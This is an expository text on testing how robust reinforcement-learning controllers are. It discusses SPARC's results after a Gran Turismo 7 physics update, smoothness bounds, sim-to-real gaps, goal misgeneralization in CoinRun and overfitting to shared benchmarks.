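The swap lowers the score by 0.01, and the wrong context lowers it by another 0.07. If the last two rows were equal, the controller would not be using the information about the car in its history. An evaluator can also compare the controller's commands directly, without driving the car. Given the same observation and two different histories, an adaptive controller should brake at different points, unlike one with a fixed behaviour.

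Changing the context in the middle of an episode shows how quickly a controller adapts. The experimenter could raise the car's mass from 75% to 125% halfway round the lap, then compare the controller's braking with its braking in a car that was heavy from the start. SPARC's history covers 50 steps, so 50 steps after the change it contains only steps from the heavier car. By then the controller should brake the same way in both runs at the same speed and position. If it still brakes as it did in the light car, it is not responding to the change.

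A crash just after the change is harder to interpret. For those 50 steps the history contains data from two different cars, which never happens in training if the context is held constant, so a controller that adapts well from the start of an episode may still fail then. Repeating the change in both directions and at several points on the track helps to distinguish slow adaptation from a change that came at a bad moment.

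## What can the sweep say about conditions it never varied?

The cells of a grid differ only in the parameters the experimenter chose to vary. In March 2025, Grooten and colleagues were able to test a change they had not chosen, when the developers of Gran Turismo 7 released an update that altered the simulated physics of the cars. The experimenters had already trained controllers on the old version and didn't know exactly what had changed, so they could not have prepared the controllers for it.

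### The physics update

They drove the same controllers around Grand Valley under the old and the new physics, with no further training. With cars absent from training, SPARC's completion rate fell from 98.06% to 97.09%, RMA's from 95.15% to 81.55%, and the observation-only controller's from 93.20% to 74.76%. All the published percentages correspond to whole numbers of cars out of 103 untrained and 412 trained ones. The table gives these counts, with the unfinished laps outside the training range of the power-and-mass sweep (out of 960) for comparison:

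| Method | Untrained cars finished, before and after | Trained cars finished, before and after | Unfinished laps in the sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 96, 77 | 412, 367 | 12 |
| History input | 97, 75 | 409, 368 | 16 |
| RMA | 98, 84 | 409, 392 | 8 |
| SPARC | 101, 100 | 412, 405 | 1 |
| Oracle | 96, 94 | 412, 411 | 7 |

Before the update, the best of the five controllers finished with at most five more untrained cars than the worst. Afterwards, the gap was 25. The new physics also caused failures in familiar cars. The observation-only controller, which had finished with all 412 of them, now failed with 45.

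Grooten and colleagues present the result as a sign that SPARC can adapt to unseen contexts, but the other rows of the table make that explanation doubtful. Like SPARC, the history-input controller receives a history, yet it lost more untrained cars than any other controller. The oracle receives no history, and its context input describes the car but not the physics, yet it lost only two untrained cars and one trained car. The three methods with the smallest losses all received the car's true context during training, which may have made them more robust, but the study doesn't test this.

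After the update, the methods ranked in the same order with untrained cars as in the power-and-mass sweep: SPARC, oracle, RMA, observation only, history input. Two unrelated orders of five methods would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching exactly, so this is some evidence that the sweep measured a kind of robustness that extends beyond power and mass. The exact match is partly luck, however, because the oracle and RMA differed by only one lap in 960 in the sweep. The sweep also did not show how large the differences would become.

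The test covers one update on one track. The published results have no error bars, and the whole-number counts suggest a single run per method, so they are better evidence about the five controllers tested than about the training methods. Nobody outside the game's developers knows how large the change was, and SPARC might also have failed after a larger one.

### What smoothness allows

A limit on how fast performance changes with the parameters can be used to estimate it between grid points, but estimating it beyond the tested range requires a stronger assumption. Chapman and colleagues' straight-line method, which uses data from one context to train for nearby ones, requires the physics and the reward to have no sudden changes in slope.

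Their method starts from the Bellman equation, on which most reinforcement learning relies. Let $Q(s,a,c)$ be the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and context $c$, with each later step counting slightly less by a factor $\gamma$. It equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next situation:

$$Q(s,a,c) = \mathbb{E}\left[R^c(s,a,s') + \gamma\,Q(s',a',c)\right].$$

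The context-enhanced Bellman equation has the same form, but straight-line estimates from the training context $c_0$ replace the true next state and reward. The reward needs two corrections, one for the direct effect of the context and one for ending up in a slightly different next state:

$$R^c \approx R^{c_0} + \left(\frac{\partial R}{\partial c} + \frac{\partial R}{\partial s'}\,\frac{\partial s'}{\partial c}\right)(c - c_0).$$

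At $c_0$ the two equations agree. Elsewhere, their solutions for a fixed controller differ by at most

$$\frac{K}{1-\gamma}\,\lVert c - c_0 \rVert^2.$$

The constant $K$ is larger if the reward or the physics curves strongly, or if the controller's actions respond sharply to its inputs. The proof adds up three errors: one in the immediate reward, one from a slightly wrong next state, and one carried back from all later steps. If the two solutions differ by less than $\delta$ for every controller considered, a controller within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the approximate problem is within $2\delta + 2\varepsilon$ of the best in the real one. For example, if $\delta = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 2$, the controller's return is at most 14 points below the best.

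The bound holds only if small differences between two situations don't grow too fast. In the version for physics without randomness, a worst-case growth factor per step, including the controller's reaction, must be below $1/\gamma$. Grooten and colleagues used a $\gamma$ of 0.9896 in Gran Turismo, which would allow growth of about 1% per step. Differences can easily grow faster than that when a car is near the limit of its grip. The method may still work there, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

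Chapman and colleagues first checked the theory in a small grid world with a cliff, where the context $c$ is the probability of slipping sideways. They set $c$ to 0.1 for training and solved both equations exactly for 100 other values. Close to 0.1, doubling the distance roughly quadrupled the error, as predicted. Further away, the approximation can fail quickly. One of their reward functions has a penalty of $100/c$ for a fall, which is 1,000 at the training value. At $c = 0.09$ the linear approximation gives a penalty of 1,100 instead of the true 1,111, but at $c = 0.05$ it gives 1,500 instead of 2,000.

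They then trained ten neural-network controllers per method and tested each for 64 episodes. One task was to hold a pendulum at a chosen angle while gravity, mass, length or the target changed. Controllers trained on data calculated from a single context consistently outperformed those trained the ordinary way, and sometimes also outperformed those trained on data simulated in nearby contexts. In another task, a four-legged robot had to run in different directions. Calculated and simulated data worked about equally well there, except over one range of directions, where calculated data did worse. In this task and in the running task with an adjustable target speed, the context changes only the reward, whose formula the designer wrote, so the pendulum task is better evidence about changes in physics.

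### Where smoothness fails

Crashes also violate this assumption, and the slope does not predict them, because a car that clears a wall by one centimetre can have the same lap time as one that clears it by a metre.

Loss of grip is similar. Suppose a bend requires a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s², and the tyres can supply up to their friction coefficient times gravity. With a coefficient of 1, the limit is 9.8 m/s², and the car follows the bend. Lowering the coefficient to 0.82 changes nothing in this simple model, because the limit is still 8.04 m/s². At 0.80 the limit is 7.85 m/s², and the car slides. The slope of the car's deviation from the bend with respect to friction is zero at a coefficient of 1, so a straight-line extrapolation from there would predict no slide at any coefficient.

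Reversed motors cause a different problem. If the simulator multiplies each command by $c$, the best command changes sign as $c$ passes zero, and a controller tested only near $c = 1$ never has to make that change. This is true even when the motion is linear in $c$ and the formula predicts it correctly at $c = −1$. If the motors can only be normal or reversed, as in the Actuator Inversion Benchmark, there are no intermediate settings to show a trend.

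### Parameters that nobody listed

The bigger problem in most sweeps is that they don't vary the important parameter. *Zero-shot Whole-Body Manipulation with a Large-Scale Soft Robotic Torso* (2025) describes a robot that handled five cardboard boxes in 25 physical trials. The boxes' weights were within the simulated range of 0.5 to 10 kg, but each simulated box had its weight at the centre, while the real boxes were empty except for a load at the bottom. A finer grid of masses would not have included a box loaded at the bottom.

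Omitting a parameter from the sweep can matter a great deal. In *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to push a box to within 3 cm of a target. When the simulator varied the box's mass and two friction coefficients, a context-blind controller succeeded in 93% of simulated tests. When the centre of mass also varied, by up to 4 cm either way, a controller trained on that variation succeeded in 68%.

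Experimenters can look for such weaknesses by changing something that stayed fixed during training. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) tests walking controllers with stiffer joints and with feet of a different shape and mass. During training, a neural network disturbed the forces at the joints to imitate errors that no list of parameters covers. Controllers trained this way kept walking on the altered feet in every run.

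Switching to another simulator changes many details at once that the grid leaves out. *PolySim* (2025) trains humanoid controllers in several simulators together and tests them in simulators not used in training. But simulators share simplifications. According to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), they usually treat a robot's parts as rigid, although real parts bend and vibrate under load, and they often model contact inaccurately. A controller can therefore pass in every simulator and still fail on hardware because of a shared simplification.

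A grid of masses and engine powers also omits sensor faults, which would change the CMDP's observation function. If a car's speed sensor reads 10% low, full throttle appears to add 10% less speed than it does, much as in a heavier car. A controller that infers mass from its history may then drive a normal car as if it were heavy, even if it handled every mass in the sweep well. Iannotta and colleagues added random errors of about 3 mm to the box's measured position in training, which prepares a controller for ordinary noise but not for a reading that freezes or drifts. *MolmoSpaces* (2026), a collection of simulated robot tasks, includes separate tests with noisy joints and blocked cameras. For the car, one could repeat a small part of the grid while freezing, delaying or shifting the readings of one sensor at a time.

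### Changes within an episode

A static grid gives each car one power and one mass for the whole lap. Biedenkapp distinguishes conditions that the environment imposes from conditions that the controller's behaviour influences. Imposed conditions often stay constant and then jump, as when a robot steps off a paved path onto grass. Conditions that the controller influences, such as battery charge or wear, tend to drift. Fuel level and tyre wear in a long race belong to this second group, since hard driving burns fuel and wears tyres faster.

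Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, changed the context during training episodes but kept it constant in every test. They used three tasks: balancing poles of different lengths, walking with a shifted 2 kg load, and driving a car from images with a shifted load. The context followed a preset pattern, such as a wave, a steady drift or a series of sudden jumps. A static baseline trained on the same few starting values without changing them. They trained controllers with and without the context as an input, using ten runs for pole balancing, eight for walking and five for driving.

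These are the interquartile means of return at the last checkpoint, averaged over test contexts inside and outside the training range. The car results are for loads shifted sideways:

| Training | Pole | Walker | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, context visible | 429 | 31 | −86 |
| Constant, context hidden | 410 | 92 | 104 |
| Best schedule, context visible | 468 | 151 | −35 |
| Best schedule, context hidden | 463 | 131 | 592 |

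The table overstates the advantage, because Mráz and Biedenkapp picked the best schedule by its score on these same test contexts, whereas constant training involved no such selection. When the context was hidden and the car's load shifted forwards or backwards, only three of the nine types of schedule beat constant training, though all nine did with sideways shifts. The constant-training runs for the car also varied widely, with the middle half scoring between −59 and 379.

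Mráz and Biedenkapp divided the possible states of the pole task into 20,736 cells to test whether changing conditions help by taking the controller to more varied states. The controller visited between 6.5% and 6.9% of the cells under every kind of training, with no significant differences. They suggest instead that the sequence of conditions within an episode prevents the controller from specialising too much.

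The study is evidence that changing conditions in training can help under constant conditions later. It doesn't show that the resulting controllers can cope with a change, because conditions stayed constant in every test. Testing every possible change would take too long. The power-and-mass grid allows 441 × 440 = 194,040 switches from one cell to another, which at two minutes each would take about nine months on one console, even with only one switching point on the track. It makes more sense to choose a few changes that can happen in use and test them at several points on the lap.

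Some changes are easy to test physically. In *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a walking robot had trained with loads of up to 3 kg. The experimenters put 5 kg on it while it walked and later took the load off. Its joints stiffened and then softened again, and it kept a proper gait.

### From simulator to hardware

Simulated sweep results can differ from hardware results both in how well each controller performs and in how the controllers rank. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) defines the gap as simulated performance minus real performance for the same controller, and separately considers whether methods that rank highly in simulation also rank highly on hardware. Choosing between controllers requires only that the ranking carry over, but deciding whether a controller is safe enough to use also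 requires that the performance level carry over.

Iannotta and colleagues measured both for their box-pushing robot. They tested each controller in 50 simulated contexts and then on 12 physical combinations of four boxes and three surfaces, with five attempts at each. The real boxes weighed between 276 and 824 g, well inside the simulated range of 100 to 1,000 g. The table gives average success rates over three runs for the context-blind controller and for three controllers that infer the context, each of which learned to do so in a different way:

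| Controller | Simulated, centre of mass fixed | Real | Simulated, centre of mass varied | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-blind | 93% | 69% | 68% | 32% |
| Learned from the true parameters | 97% | 71% | 67% | 33% |
| Learned by predicting the next state | 99% | 78% | 78% | 48% |
| Learned from reward | 97% | 78% | 59% | 31% |

With a fixed centre of mass, all four controllers were nearly perfect in simulation but failed in more than a fifth of attempts on hardware. Success rates fell further in the harder version, by 28 to 36 percentage points. The ranking by average return changed much less. It was the same in simulation and on hardware in the harder version, and two adjacent controllers swapped places in the easier one. One of the three reward-trained controllers in the harder version had failed to learn the task even in simulation, which explains much of that method's low average.

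Simulators can also underestimate real success. *DREAM* (2026) tests the same checkpoints on a robot and in a simulated reconstruction of its workspace. Simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points below real success, but the comparison between types of controller held in both. Subtracting a standard amount therefore can't correct a simulated score.

The ranking may depend on minor settings. In one navigation study covered by the survey, the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.603 when robots slid along obstacles they hit, and 0.875 with a more carefully tuned response to collisions. On *MolmoSpaces*, the correlation was 0.96 for picking up objects, based on 752 real attempts, but less certain for opening and closing things. Making a simulation harsher doesn't necessarily help. When Khor and Weng pushed a simulated humanoid's ankles and feet to imitate uneven ground, its joints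 moved much more irregularly than the real robot's.

Direct comparisons of a parameter sweep with hardware are usually narrow:

- *IMPACT* (2026) reports that a controller trained to move objects of one mass got worse as the simulated mass increased. A physical version trained at 2.5 kg succeeded in 18 of 25 attempts at that mass and in none of 25 at 5 kg. The trend is the same, but the simulated controller had trained at 0.2 kg, so the results don't show whether the simulator places the limit correctly.
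- *CLF-RL* (2025) adds 8 kg to a simulated humanoid but at most 3.55 kg to the real one. The same method did better than the baseline in both cases. The hardware test covers less than half of the simulated load.
- *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (2025) compares controllers for a free-flying space robot. The one trained on a wider range of masses did slightly better in simulation, but only the one trained on a narrower range reached hardware, so the ranking remains untested.

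A fair comparison also needs the same controller on the same task. The robot in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) averaged 9.8 m/s on a simulated trail and 3.0 to 3.8 m/s outdoors, but with different controllers. When one controller drove the same indoor circuit, it took 6.1 seconds per lap in simulation and 6.85 on hardware, an 11% drop in speed.

SPARC's simulated results have not yet been compared with tests on physical robots, which Grooten and colleagues name as future work. A useful first experiment would reproduce about ten cells from a simulated sweep by adding weights to a real robot, including some cells where the controller nearly failed. If the controller fails at a much lower load than in simulation, the sweep's other results should also be treated with caution.

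### Skill and the learned goal

A sweep over physical parameters measures how well a controller does what earned reward in training. It can't distinguish two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every cell of the grid.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated the difference in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained controllers on the platform game CoinRun, which rewards the player for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the controllers still avoided obstacles and enemies competently, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The controllers had learned a skill that worked in new levels, but their goal matched the intended one only when the coin was at the end.

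Testing these controllers over a grid of gravity and running speed, with the coin in its usual place, would not distinguish a controller that heads for the coin from one that heads for the right-hand end. Both would take the same route in every cell and earn the same return. More cells, more episodes or a wider range would not help, but testing on even one level with the coin in a different place could reveal the difference.

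Placing the coin at random in a small share of training levels made the failure less common, because the two goals then sometimes earned different rewards. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* followed up another of the 2022 experiments, in which controllers had to choose between an object with the trained goal's colour and one with its shape. Across more than 1,000 trained controllers, the preference could change with the random seed alone.

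An experimenter can add such a test to a driving study by listing what always accompanies the reward in training. If a grandstand is beside every finish line, a controller that drives from camera images may have learned to head for grandstands. Varying the car's mass won't reveal this because the grandstand stays beside the finish line, so at least one test should move the grandstand. The experimenter should then record where the car goes as well as its score, because a car that crashes on the way to the finish needs a different fix from one that drives smoothly to the wrong place.

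### When everyone uses the same test range

A published test range is most informative the first time it is used. Later researchers know which cells are difficult and keep the ideas that score well there, so the range becomes less informative even if no one trains on the test cells.

Part of the resulting progress is luck, as it is when researchers pick the best of many checkpoints. If they try 200 equally good variants of a method and each lap-time ratio has a standard error of 0.003, the best variant will look about 0.008 better than it is. That is close to SPARC's published lead over RMA. If researchers publish only the best variant, readers can't see that they tried 199 others.

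Other improvements are real but limited to the conditions on the grid. If a designer trained on cars with 50% to 150% of normal power and mass, all 441 cells would be inside the training range. Scores would improve in the 320 cells that used to be outside it, but that would not show that the controller copes better with cars beyond the grid. Giving the controller the power-to-mass ratio as an input would also help on this grid, but not with worn tyres.

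Organisers can slow this down by keeping some test settings secret, limiting the number of submissions and replacing the settings from time to time. When replacing them, varying new parameters is better than choosing new values for the old ones. Authors can help by reporting how many variants they tried and the training range of each.

Gran Turismo's developers change the game's physics for their own reasons, so their updates give experimenters replacement physics without having to build it. An experimenter could save the controllers before each update and rerun them afterwards, with several runs per method and on more than one track. A few updates would show whether SPARC's loss of a single car it hadn't trained on, in March 2025, was typical.
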